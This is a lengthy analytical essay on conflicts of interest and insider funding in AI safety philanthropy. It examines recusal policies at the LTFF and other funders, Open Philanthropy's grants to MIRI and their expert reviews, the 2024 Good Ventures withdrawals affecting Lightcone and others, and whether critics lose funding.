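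Commenters wanted managers with conflicts of interest to withdraw from more decisions. One proposed that a conflicted manager could share what they knew while the others voted. The drafter replied that usually only one or two managers understood a given project, and that the whole fund couldn't spend more than about an hour on each grant. If the manager who understood the project withdrew, the others would either pass up the grant or take that manager's word for it, in which case their votes would reflect their trust in that manager. Another commenter argued that if the conflicted manager decided anyway, the policy had achieved nothing.

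Both views are right about a part-time committee with an hour to spend. The difficulty comes more from the lack of time than from the rule, and a fund with full-time staff could have a second person learn the subject.

EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, later moved closer to the commenters' position. In January 2022 it shared a beta version of its internal policy, according to *Make Conflict of Interest Policies Public*, a post that urged EA funders to publish their rules. By default, managers with a romantic partner, close friend, housemate or close colleague among the applicants would neither discuss the grant nor vote on it. They would also lose access to the evaluation document so that colleagues could speak freely, but they could still answer questions as an ordinary reference would. If nobody else could judge the application, the fund would try to pass it to another good grantmaker. It would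 consider going ahead with the conflicted manager involved only if that failed. Managers did not have to disclose any of this in the fund's public reports.

So the default in 2022 was to step aside privately, whereas Zhu had disclosed his conflicts and kept his vote. On paper, the fund had become stricter about conflicts, even though its notices had become rarer. The critics' stronger complaint is that donors couldn't tell from the outside whether fewer notices reflected stricter rules or more carelessness.

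The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also required its recommenders to sit out decisions where they had a conflict of interest, at least in 2021. But outsiders have trouble checking even obvious ties, because they may not know who the recommenders are. Only six of the twelve recommenders agreed to be named in SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

### How the rules compare with NIH and NSF

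The two largest US funders of academic science are less flexible. Federal regulations require National Institutes of Health (NIH) reviewers to withdraw from judging an application if they have a real conflict of interest. Reviewers normally have one if they work for the applicant's institution, or if a close relative or professional associate has a stake in the application. A professional associate is anyone with whom the reviewer has done research or other significant professional work in the past three years. Reviewers also withdraw over an apparent conflict if a reasonable person would question their impartiality.

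The National Science Foundation (NSF) gives its panelists a list of ties that they must report to the official in charge, who decides how to handle them. The list includes a seat on the applicant's governing board, a job at the same institution in the past year and a joint paper in the past four years. Panelists must report a tie to a doctoral adviser no matter how old it is. NSF also gives close personal friendship as an example of other ties that might affect, or appear to affect, a panelist's judgment.

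Under the NIH rules, Beckstead could not have reviewed an application from a charity where he was a trustee. Karnofsky would very probably have had to stay out of the OpenAI decision, since Amodei was an OpenAI employee who advised him, shared his house and was about to become his brother-in-law. The case of Zhu's friendship with Siegenfeld is less clear, and the outcome might have depended on whether Zhu thought to report it.

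NIH can waive its rules when it has no other practical way to get expert advice. The LTFF's managers made much the same argument, but NIH needs the exception less often. An NIH review panel typically has around twenty members and can bring in more for a particular application, so if one member steps aside, there is usually still someone who understands the application. NIH reviewers only give advice, while other officials receive the applications and make the final decision. An Open Philanthropy investigator could find the applicant, assess the proposal and write the recommendation, so a conflicted investigator had more chances to help a friend.

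Ordinary private foundations are a fairer comparison in some ways, and their rules often focus on money. The Mellon Foundation's *Conflicts of Interest and Disclosure Policy* requires everyone it covers to file a statement of their conflicts, and defines a financial interest as a potential economic benefit or a job with the other party. The MacArthur Foundation's definitions cover jobs, board seats, ownership, loans and blood relatives, but not friends or housemates, though its staff can't work on a grant in which they have a conflict. AI safety funders recognize more kinds of ties than MacArthur does and are more willing to let people with ties stay involved. Some EA programs go further. *COI policies for grantmakers* quotes one that lets people propose grants to friends, coworkers and even themselves, with extra screening, and rules out mainly grants to romantic partners.

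### Why the most open funder can look worst

Published disclosures give only a minimum count of ties between grantmakers and the people they fund. For a tie to be disclosed, the grantmaker has to consider it relevant, the policy has to cover that kind of tie, and the funder has to choose to publish it. At the LTFF in 2019, the conflicted manager's vote also had to matter to the outcome. Three ties in that round met all these conditions, and at least three more became public only because Habryka tended to explain his reasoning at length.

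The publicly known ties are also unrepresentative. When Open Philanthropy deleted old disclosures, it kept ones that people were already discussing, so those still public are probably more striking than those it deleted.

Counting disclosures can make a funder look more likely to fund its friends just because it discloses more. Suppose one funder makes 100 grants, has close ties to 20 of the recipients and discloses all 20, while another makes 100 grants, has close ties to 60 recipients and discloses five. The second is three times as likely to fund its friends, but a count of disclosures would make the first look four times as likely. Something like this has happened to the LTFF. ConcernedEAs could cite its 2019 notes only because the fund had published them. Open Philanthropy made far larger grants, but after August 2017 it published much less of this kind for critics to quote.

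Critics who treat each disclosure as an admission of guilt give other funders a reason to disclose nothing. But silence can also reduce trust. One commenter on the LTFF's draft wrote that he trusted Open Philanthropy's work significantly less because it no longer disclosed conflicts, so he had to assume that any decision might be biased. He also thought the LTFF owed its donors more openness than Open Philanthropy did, because Open Philanthropy mostly advised a few people who could ask to see the private details.

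A funder could answer most of this objection by publishing totals without naming anyone. Coefficient Giving's legal team already has each investigator's list of relationships and recommends how to handle each conflict. Coefficient Giving could publish each year how many grants went to an investigator's close friend, partner or former employer, how much money was involved, and how often the investigator withdrew. A fund as small as the LTFF would have to combine several years of data, because people could guess who the friends were in a round of 13 grants.

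## Why did Open Philanthropy fund MIRI in 2016 despite sceptical technical reviews?

Open Philanthropy explained its 2016 grant to MIRI, the Berkeley research group, in unusual detail. That explanation is better evidence of how much personal ties mattered than a disclosure, which shows only that a grantmaker knew a grantee. Open Philanthropy asked a dozen experts to judge MIRI's research, concluded that most of it was unimpressive and unlikely to do much about the risks of advanced AI, and gave MIRI $500,000 anyway. By early 2020 it had recommended another $14.1 million.

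MIRI had two of the three kinds of insider tie. Its former director, Luke Muehlhauser, had joined Open Philanthropy's staff in 2015, and Open Philanthropy considered MIRI part of the EA community and close to its own values. Conversations with MIRI had also contributed to Open Philanthropy's decision to work on AI risk. But Holden Karnofsky, one of the three people behind the grant decision, had published a critique of MIRI in 2012, when it was still called the Singularity Institute.

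### What did the experts read?

MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months that it considered especially noteworthy. Each dealt with one of two puzzles from its "Agent Foundations" agenda, which is theoretical work on how a very capable AI should reason, done before anyone knows how to build one.

Four results were about logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory gives a statement a probability of exactly 1 if it follows from the rules of mathematics, and 0 if its opposite does. So the claim that the digit a googol places into π is a 7 must get 0 or 1, even though nobody can calculate that far and a sensible person would say one in ten. MIRI wanted rules for making such estimates that a program could follow.

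The remaining result was about reflective reasoning. Suppose a program may replace its own code only after proving that the new version is safe. The new version must do the same for its successor, so the program has to prove things about a system that itself proves things. Gödel's incompleteness theorems rule out the obvious solution, because a sufficiently powerful consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar got around this by building a tower of levels inside an existing proof-checking program, where each level can be used to prove that the one below it is reliable. This lets the self-modifying program safely approve a fixed number of upgrades. Allowing more upgrades requires a taller tower, which requires stronger mathematical assumptions.

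Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Each of the four papers was reviewed by two of them. Open Philanthropy also commissioned eight outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and one graduate student. It assigned two to each paper except Fallenstein and Kumar's, which got one because so few people had the right background. That makes seven assignments for eight reviewers, a difference Open Philanthropy didn't explain. Daniel Dewey, its program officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. Then the advisers and the decision-makers met for a day.

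The outside experts never saw the fifth result, called logical induction. MIRI hadn't written it up and wanted to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation and reviewed it.

Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favor work by newer staff, partly to see what an extra hire might add. It also wanted to avoid older papers on which Christiano might have collaborated. That was sensible, but the advisers had another interest in the outcome because they were judging a rival to their own approach. As MIRI (2016) pointed out, all four had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about safety problems in machine learning, and Open Philanthropy had said it wanted to fund related work.

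### "Nontrivial, but unimpressive"

Open Philanthropy summarized the reviewers' view of MIRI's work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. Its advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more in that time. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015.

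The advisers also doubted that the problems mattered much. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if powerful AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, in which neural networks learn from large amounts of data. Such systems would probably reason by rules of thumb rather than by proving theorems.

The individual reviews in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) are more varied than the summary. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper clearly stood out. Its outside reviewer called it an important milestone and guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. One of the advisers thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but was still "really unexcited about this as safety research".

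The harshest comments were about a paper on learning to predict the results of computations when the answers arrive later and later. One outside reviewer found gaps in the main proof and thought an expert could get similar results in a couple of weeks, while another thought a competent graduate student would need a day or two. They also disagreed about whether the question was new. One knew of no other paper that considered unlimited delays, but the other listed earlier work that already covered them. On a paper about the logical consistency of probabilities, a reviewer wrote that MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". The same reviewer admitted to only skimming MIRI's other papers, and was enthusiastic about the general area.

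These reviewers, who had no obvious reason to flatter MIRI and mostly did not, were the kind of outside check that critics of insider funding usually ask for.

### MIRI expected this

Before the reviews began, Open Philanthropy's Nick Beckstead asked Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, to predict how they would turn out. Soares published his forecasts in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). The table shows the probability he gave each verdict from the outside reviewers, with the actual reception in the last column.

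| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL (Fallenstein and Kumar) | 25% | 65% | 10% | Impressed its one outside reviewer |
| Optimal Predictors | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Mostly unimpressed |
| Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays | 35% | 57% | 8% | Poor |

He was right about the general reception, but he had given the one paper that clearly impressed its outside reviewer only a 10% chance of doing so. He also wrote that he'd be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, and one did claim to find some. (A colleague of his then posted clarifications to the proof.)

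Soares accepted many of the criticisms. He called the second outside review of the paper on delays "quite good" and agreed with nearly all of it. But he argued that the reviewers had looked at two halves of one discovery. *Inductive Coherence* gives a method for keeping probabilities consistent with logic, so that the probabilities of two mutually exclusive claims never add up to more than 1. The paper on delays gives a method for learning from patterns, so that a program that has seen many digits of π treats 3 and 5 as equally likely. The simple methods for doing each turned out to be incompatible, which MIRI considered the interesting part. It developed logical induction to combine them. One adviser had noticed the conflict and thought it might lead to something more exciting.

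Soares traced the remaining disagreement to two beliefs. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about making very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more optimistic that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. He didn't expect future systems to be theorem provers, but he thought a rule of thumb probably wouldn't work well if the method it approximated wouldn't work.

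MIRI also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, unless they had time for a much longer conversation. If so, the poor reviews were weak evidence against MIRI. In comments that Soares published, Yudkowsky said he expected any technique that truly worked to have a simple core, and a reviewer who hadn't spent years on the problem would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He saw a complicated proof as a sign that MIRI was still flailing.

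This could be correct, since simple ideas often look obvious afterward. But it leaves a funder with almost nothing to go on, because a result that reviewers call easy might be deep, and one they call hard might mean MIRI is confused. The only people who can judge the work are those who have spent years talking to MIRI, and most of them will be insiders.

### Why give anything?

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It rejected that amount because of the reviews, but it gave several reasons for still funding MIRI.

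Open Philanthropy wasn't confident in its sceptical verdict. MIRI had worked on AI risk for years when few others did, so hardly anyone was clearly qualified to assess its work. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest of the four advisers, tended to be the most optimistic. Mainstream funders were also unlikely to support such unusual research, so if Open Philanthropy was wrong to doubt it, probably no one else would make up for the mistake.

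Open Philanthropy hoped MIRI would bring more technical people into the field and make the field's thinking more varied. MIRI was unusually pessimistic about AI safety, and Open Philanthropy thought it useful for someone to look for ways standard approaches could fail. MIRI's research might also improve, since some of its staff had just begun a second agenda closer to ordinary machine learning.

Open Philanthropy wanted to recognize MIRI's past work. MIRI had been writing in depth since at least 2001 about how to give an AI the right values, when very few people paid attention to the problem. It had also given substantial early support to two other Open Philanthropy grantees, the Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC. The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some money for its early work on AI values, but Open Philanthropy reported no such consensus for any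 of its other reasons.

MIRI's staff had also spent a lot of time on the review. Open Philanthropy thought this justified a "participation grant", although it said this alone wouldn't justify the full amount. It expected to ask for much more of their time later. MIRI could use new money quickly because it already worked only on this problem. MIRI also seemed "particularly well-aligned with our values, particularly with respect to effective altruism". Open Philanthropy listed this alignment among other considerations near the end and left it out of the summary at the top.

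Open Philanthropy also listed objections. It thought MIRI communicated undiplomatically and had made some mainstream researchers reluctant to work on AI safety for fear of being associated with MIRI. It also said some MIRI staff had behaved unprofessionally. MIRI's staff saw this text before publication, so they had a chance to dispute it.

Open Philanthropy said it could have defended any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000 because that amount would best signal its attitude, and said it expected to give similar amounts to its stronger academic grantees. MIRI already had more than a year's spending in reserve, so it didn't need the grant to survive.

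### From $500,000 to $14.6 million

| Award date | Amount | Period | What Open Philanthropy said had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | First general grant |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | One very positive review, and more grants to others |
| February 2019, increased that November | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Nothing basic; a committee set the amount |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Nothing basic; a committee set the amount |
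| Total | $14,606,250 | | |

(A separate $150,000 for a program to retrain people for AI safety work would bring the total to about $14.8 million.)

In 2016 Open Philanthropy said there was a strong chance it would renew the grant after a year. It planned a deeper reassessment after two years. Before renewing again, it wanted to see a stronger and easier-to-check case that the Agent Foundations work was relevant, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit. It said it would probably stop funding MIRI within two or three years without a stronger case for the research.

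Open Philanthropy renewed and increased MIRI's funding in 2017, sooner than it had expected. The new grant provided $1.25 million a year for three years, two and a half times the earlier annual rate. Its total exceeded the $3 million that Open Philanthropy had decided against in 2016, and its term ran past the date of the planned reassessment.

Open Philanthropy gave two reasons. First, a machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. The researcher was interested in AI safety, had an outstanding reputation in the field, and was endorsed by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI. Second, it had made more AI grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

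The review partly met the conditions. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had said it would remain uncertain about logical induction until MIRI wrote it up, so it was reasonable to change its mind when a strong expert liked the finished result. But it was still skeptical that MIRI's research was valuable, based on its advisers' opinions on balance, and it cited no results from the machine learning agenda. It thought there was now a better case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, but didn't say how large that chance was.

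One enthusiastic review after a dozen mostly cool ones is also weaker evidence than it seems. If 13 experts each had an independent one in ten chance of loving a mediocre result, there would be about a 75% chance that at least one of them would love it. This comparison isn't quite fair to MIRI, because the enthusiastic reviewer read a newer and probably better result than those the outside experts had seen. But Open Philanthropy published its decision without the review or the reviewer's name, so readers couldn't judge how much weight the review deserved.

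The explanations then became very short. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as before and had set the amount by averaging the votes of its committee for EA organizations. It gave almost the same explanation for the 2020 grant, the largest of the four.

Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) records $6,243,750 of that money. The other $1.46 million was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, through a partnership with Open Philanthropy. According to MIRI (2020), Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership and other funders covered his share. Counting the rest of the 2019 grant, MIRI expected $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy for two years, or roughly 60% of its budget. That was nearly three times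 the annual amount Open Philanthropy had considered too generous in 2016.

### What became of the research?

In December 2020, *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) announced that MIRI's main research effort had "largely failed". The effort, begun in 2017, sought new foundations for AI that would be easier to make safe than systems built with today's machine learning methods. Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Soares wasn't sure whether the fault lay with MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the theory behind it.

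In 2016 the experts had reviewed MIRI's Agent Foundations work, which MIRI continued alongside its new research and still published in part. Open Philanthropy increased its support in 2017 because of a review of the older research, the same year that MIRI started moving its main effort to the new research. MIRI kept most of the new research private by default, so outside experts couldn't review it the way they had reviewed the older work.

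Opinions of the older work still differ. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a MIRI employee, speaking personally, called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. The same person thought a later research push, which they dated to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. An employee defending a fundraiser has an obvious interest in making the first claim, but the second reflects fairly badly on MIRI. The advisers' doubts about relevance have been supported in one respect, since the most capable AI systems did come from deep learning.

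The 2020 grant covered 2020 and 2021. ConcernedEAs reported in January 2023 that Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more than $14 million. That total fits the grants up to 2020, so it's unlikely that another grant as large as the 2020 one followed in the next two years. MIRI skipped its formal fundraiser in 2020 because it already had so much support, and over two thirds of the money it listed for that year came from Open Philanthropy. By 2025 it was asking the public for money again.

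### Favoritism, a bet or a reward?

The most suggestive evidence of favoritism is that in 2017 Open Philanthropy named "value alignment with us" as one of four main strengths in its original case for MIRI, although it had barely mentioned this a year earlier. It also said that it wouldn't generally make a comparable grant to any lab based on one such positive review alone. An unfamiliar group with the same supportive reviewer would therefore probably have received less, though partly because it lacked MIRI's long history in the field.

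The 2016 decision is a poor fit for ordinary favoritism. A funder that wanted to help its friends could have skipped the outside reviewers, and it didn't need to publish their harsh criticism. The only personal ties on record here are with the reviewers, since two of the four advisers, Christiano and Amodei, were Karnofsky's housemates by March 2017. If he trusted his housemates too much, that could have hurt MIRI, since the advisers as a group were skeptical. Christiano was the exception, and he had also co-written a paper with two MIRI researchers.

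A reasoned bet explains the first grant much better. Open Philanthropy had little confidence in any verdict on MIRI, thought a neglected approach might matter a great deal, and granted a third of the amount it had considered. Hits-based giving is supposed to work this way, and the later failure of some of the research doesn't show that the bet was unreasonable. This explanation is weaker for the 2019 and 2020 grants. The money kept growing while the published pros and cons stayed the same, and a "nontrivial chance" of enormous value could justify almost any spending if nobody has to estimate that chance.

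A wish to reward MIRI's past influence could also explain the 2016 grant, since that was the one reason nearly everyone involved accepted. It can't easily explain why the annual payment grew almost ninefold in four years, because MIRI's early writing was no more influential in 2020 than in 2016. Rewarding pioneers also puts outsiders at a disadvantage, because nobody who entered the field later could have earned credit for writing about AI risk in 2001, however good their research was.

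The 2016 grant looks mainly like a small bet combined with a thank-you. New evidence appeared in 2017, and shared values probably helped MIRI receive more money in response than a stranger would have. Open Philanthropy published too little about the two committee grants, which make up 71% of the total, to distinguish between the three explanations. It would help to know how each committee member voted and whether any of them had worked with MIRI.

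## Are insiders turned down, and do critics lose funding?

Ties to funders don't guarantee money. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, stopped supporting several well-connected groups in the EA and rationalist communities. In 2025 the Center for AI Policy stopped operating after five funders turned it down. Most of the published evidence about critics concerns their fear of losing funding, so it is harder to tell whether they actually lose it.

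### The 2024 withdrawals

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes" and no longer planned to enter new causes. The sub-causes made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. Its leaders felt stretched too thin after several years of rapid growth and wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies that they felt more committed to. They said they had made the decision without Open Philanthropy's staff and that it was "not reflective of the value of" the grantees' work.

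Neither organization published a list of the areas it had dropped, according to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. People who worked in those areas pieced one together in public discussions. Their list included wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and parts of the rationalist community. Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy said Good Ventures would also not fund research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, which his staff had wanted to explore.

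Rethink Priorities lost funding despite its long-standing institutional ties to the funders. Good Ventures' money had supported much of its recent work on shrimp and insects. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, agreed to sustain the insect work through 2026, but the other invertebrate and wild animal projects still lacked secure funding some months later. The lost grants weren't for AI safety, but they came from the same donors.

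Dustin Moskovitz gave a fuller explanation in the comments under Berger's announcement. He thought the dropped areas were generally valuable, but that supporting them used up energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of than money. For example, he worried that research on digital minds would lead people to think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious. He objected when readers reduced his reasons to a fear of bad publicity. He said he no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgment enough to accept its recommendations by default.

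### Why did Lightcone lose its largest funder?

Lightcone, which runs LessWrong and a conference campus in Berkeley, is the most useful test of the charge. Its head, Oliver Habryka, had been an LTFF manager and had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Open Philanthropy recommended $4.5 million for Lightcone over two years, and then another $2.96 million (Open Philanthropy, 2023). The second award included a $370,000 "exit grant" for Lightcone's work other than LessWrong and new projects, so Open Philanthropy had begun to withdraw some of its support before Good Ventures announced its own withdrawal.

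After the announcement, Open Philanthropy never decided whether to renew the rest because Good Ventures had left the whole area, according to a grantmaker who had worked on several of the Lightcone grants. The grantmaker thought LessWrong had done a great deal to bring people into AI safety, based partly on surveys Open Philanthropy ran in 2020 and 2023, which drew about 200 and 350 responses from people it thought were doing promising work. But the grantmaker also suspected that extra money for Lightcone would achieve less than the average dollar had, and wasn't sure whether Open Philanthropy would have renewed if Good Ventures had stayed.

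Moskovitz objected to the rationalists' norm of trying to judge an idea separately from who holds it and what it might be used for. He thought this made room for fringe opinions, even at events that other people hosted. "I can control whether I fuel it," he wrote. He didn't want to discover that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. He had first tried to deal with the problem grant by grant, but found that his impressions of a project when he funded it were a poor guide to what happened later.

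Habryka thought Moskovitz was blacklisting a whole community and asked him to judge each group by its effect on AI risk. He also complained that Open Philanthropy had for years discouraged him from building ways for other donors to give, including SFF and Lightspeed Grants, and had declined to pay for them. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, answered that Jaan Tallinn was the natural person to pay for tools for distributing Tallinn's money. Habryka replied that Lightspeed was meant to attract donors besides Tallinn. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear that Open Philanthropy might have dissuaded Habryka and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time.

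Lightcone lost its funding even though, as Moskovitz himself wrote, many people at Open Philanthropy agreed with Habryka and wanted to keep working with him. Friendship therefore explains the outcome poorly. The decision depended on whether the donor still shared the group's outlook, including its views on whom to invite to a conference. This supports the critics' complaint about shared views more than their complaint about friends.

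Lightcone had already received two large awards, though, and losing a renewal is weak evidence of whether its ties had made the first one easier to get. Moskovitz and his wife also made the decision themselves, so it doesn't show how Open Philanthropy's own grantmakers treated people they knew.

Lightcone survived on donations, which covered almost exactly the gap of about $3.1 million between its spending and its earnings in 2025. Habryka then asked for $2 million to keep it running through 2026 and warned that he would probably close it if he raised less than $1.4 million. SFF offered to add 12.5% to donations, up to $325,000. Moskovitz now contributes to Habryka's Lightcone Commons, so the break between them wasn't permanent.

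Good Ventures has partly reversed the other withdrawals too. By October 2025 it was open to recommendations on digital minds and to a wider range of AI policy work on the political right, case by case.

### Five refusals

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) wanted Congress to regulate advanced AI. The LTFF rejected it in March 2024 with a form letter, and Open Philanthropy, Longview, SFF and Macroscopic also turned it down. CAIP's director, Jason Green-Lowe, later published several of the refusals and argued that funders should use scoring rubrics.

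Open Philanthropy gave the fullest reasons. It praised CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes" and thought its lobbying record wasn't strong enough. It also applied an "especially high bar" to groups with CAIP's legal status, which lets a US nonprofit lobby more freely than an ordinary charity but gives it less favorable tax treatment. Longview wrote that CAIP was "doing good work" but that AI policy had more promising opportunities than Longview's donors could fund. Macroscopic said only that it had consulted some grantmaking advisers and decided against a grant.

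CAIP was less of an insider than Lightcone, but an LTFF manager had worked there until February 2024, a month before the fund rejected it. Green-Lowe says he asked the manager several times why CAIP wasn't a priority, and got little beyond a general feeling that political advocacy was unpromising and that CAIP wasn't producing the right results. The manager may have played no part in the decision, since the fund's default rule was to keep close colleagues out of it. But the connection didn't get CAIP funded, and may have hurt it if he told others what he thought.

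CAIP also shared the funders' concern that AI could cause a catastrophe, but not their preferences about how to prevent one. Green-Lowe had counted three researchers for every advocate in US AI governance and, on the grantmaking teams, four people with a research background for every one with an advocacy background. He thought grantmakers found research more familiar, and that some had warm relationships with the researchers they funded. Another LTFF manager worried that CAIP was blurring the difference between unreliable software and an AI that might wipe out humanity. Green-Lowe replied with three recent articles in which CAIP had plainly stated the danger to humanity.

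These are disagreements about strategy, which funders are supposed to have views on. The refusals look like favoritism only if a group with the same record and a more familiar style would have got the money. Green-Lowe doesn't identify such a group, and Open Philanthropy and Longview both told him that others were doing better work.

It's also unclear how many separate judgments the five refusals represent. Longview consulted its "most reliable donors", Macroscopic consulted advisers, and one SFF recommender relied on contacts in Washington. If they all talked to the same few people, a bad reputation with those people could have led to most of the refusals. If they didn't, five funders independently decided that their money was better spent elsewhere. Neither Green-Lowe nor anyone else can tell from the emails which happened.

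CAIP did not find enough money elsewhere. By June 2025 it could no longer pay any staff and had stopped operating. Green-Lowe estimates that CAIP cost the movement about $2 million.

Apart Research, an AI safety group that had received grants from Open Philanthropy, had a milder complaint. It blamed a last-minute fundraising effort partly on the funder's "somewhat limited engagement" with its grants, and felt it had missed the chance to answer the reviewers' doubts. Soren Messner-Zidell, a senior director at the Brookings Institution with more than 15 years in public advocacy, applied from outside the network. Open Philanthropy negotiated with him for several weeks over an AI safety communications project, then turned him down without a detailed explanation. Both an existing grantee and an outsider got poor feedback, so it isn't much evidence of favoritism, although an applicant with friends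 at the funder might learn the reasons informally.

### "Democratising Risk"

Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote "Democratising Risk", the best-known paper in the dispute over criticism and funding. It argued that much of the methodology used to study existential risk made no sense. It also argued that people reasonably disagree about which risks are worth taking, and that a fair political process, rather than a small group with one vision of a good future, should therefore decide. Kemp worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, part of the field that the paper criticized.

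Cremer described the reaction in her 2023 Vox essay, *How effective altruists ignored risk*. Some effective altruists urged her and Kemp not to publish, fearing that donors would stop giving and that the authors' institutions might disappear. Others objected to the word "elitist" or complained that the paper wasn't "loving enough". Cremer and Kemp spent months defending it.

Cremer and her co-author published the paper anyway. By her account, colleagues predicted that it would endanger funding, but she doesn't name a donor who threatened to withdraw money or anyone who lost a grant over it. The prediction still did some damage, because if people who know the donors expect them to punish criticism, junior researchers will probably keep quiet, even if the donors wouldn't punish it.

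Cremer also received about a dozen private messages thanking her for speaking up or admitting to fear. One person said they had been "too cowardly to post on the issue publicly". Another wrote that, after trying to criticize the system, "someone decided I was a troublemaker that should not be funded." This is the most direct claim in Cremer's essay that criticism cost somebody funding, but it comes from an unnamed person who doesn't identify the funder or the application. That person may have been right, or may have had a weak proposal and guessed at the reason. ConcernedEAs, who stayed anonymous out of the same fear, made reports that are just as hard to check.

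Cremer's critique drew 253 comments, and the movement held an essay contest for criticisms of itself. In February 2022 she also spent an hour urging Will MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who helped found EA, to adopt her reforms, which included protection for whistleblowers and reporting of conflicts of interest. By her account nothing came of it, which suggests that leaders found it easier to welcome criticism than to act on it.

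### Have funders paid their critics?

An Open Philanthropy staff member who worked on AI governance wrote in late 2024 that the organization had funded hundreds of people who had major disagreements with it, including about whether AI poses catastrophic risks at all. That counts against the idea that grantees must accept all EA beliefs. But it doesn't show whether people lose funding for accusing the organization of bad judgment or cronyism.

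To show that staff and grantees could speak freely, the same person posted examples of them criticizing the leading AI companies. The list mistakenly included two journalists at Future Perfect, a Vox section that Open Philanthropy had never funded. Criticism of AI companies also doesn't show what happens to people who criticize Open Philanthropy, which is the worry here. Transformer's article on the insularity of AI safety is better evidence, because it reported on personal ties at Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder.

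It is unclear whether Lightcone lost funding because of criticism. Habryka publicly told Moskovitz that he thought the combined grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were quite bad for the world, but this was after the funding was withdrawn. He had grievances before then, and the funder probably knew about some of them. Moskovitz's stated objection was to what rationalists tolerated, not to what they said about him. One commenter guessed that publicly criticizing Good Ventures or Moskovitz would hurt a group's chances of a grant, and that criticizing Open Philanthropy would matter much less.

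Moskovitz did accept, based on Habryka's account of how Open Philanthropy's staff felt, that his decisions had a chilling effect. He said he hadn't intended it and would try to reduce it. He also said he had chosen to explain his decisions less because people used every explanation as material for a new attack. So criticism can make a funder more secretive even if the critic never loses a grant over it.

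### What the rejected applications could show

People often criticize a funder after it has turned them down, as Green-Lowe did, so a list of critics will include many people without grants even if criticism has no effect on funding. A useful study would compare the results of applicants who had criticized a funder before applying with those of similar applicants who had not.

Few funders publish how many applications they reject, though the LTFF did for the year to March 2023. An Open Philanthropy staff member said only that it declined "the vast majority" of the opportunities it came across, and warned that most outside guesses about its reasons were wrong. Totals wouldn't settle much, because they don't show which applicants were critics.

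Suppose the LTFF's files showed that ten of its critics had applied and only one had received a grant. At the fund's 30% acceptance rate, three grants would be typical. But even if the fund ignored criticism completely, there would be about a 15% chance that it funded one of them or none. A small field with few open critics may never produce enough cases to detect a moderate penalty for criticism, and the files would omit people who decided it was safer not to publish, or not to apply.

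## When is personal trust a good reason to fund someone?

Personal trust is a good reason to fund someone when it comes from seeing how they work, and when the grantmaker adjusts for how much she likes them. Such trust can lead a completely fair funder to back people it knows at more than twice the rate of equally able strangers.

### What does a colleague know that a proposal leaves out?

The case for funding people on personal trust starts with how slow and ambiguous AI safety results are. A grant might pay for two years of theory about systems that nobody has built, and at the end experts may disagree about whether the theory matters, as they did about MIRI's. The proposal isn't much of a guide either, because a good researcher will drop half her plan as she learns more. The funder is therefore relying on her judgment about what to drop and her honesty about ideas that fail. Every applicant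 claims to have both qualities, but someone who shared an office with her for two years has seen how she behaves after losing an argument.

Oliver Habryka defended relying on personal trust when forum readers complained that knowing an LTFF manager seemed to help people get grants. He said he hardly went to parties and knew people mostly from working on problems with them. He considered a few hours of joint work much better evidence than an interview, where the interviewer has to see past the applicant's efforts to look competent.

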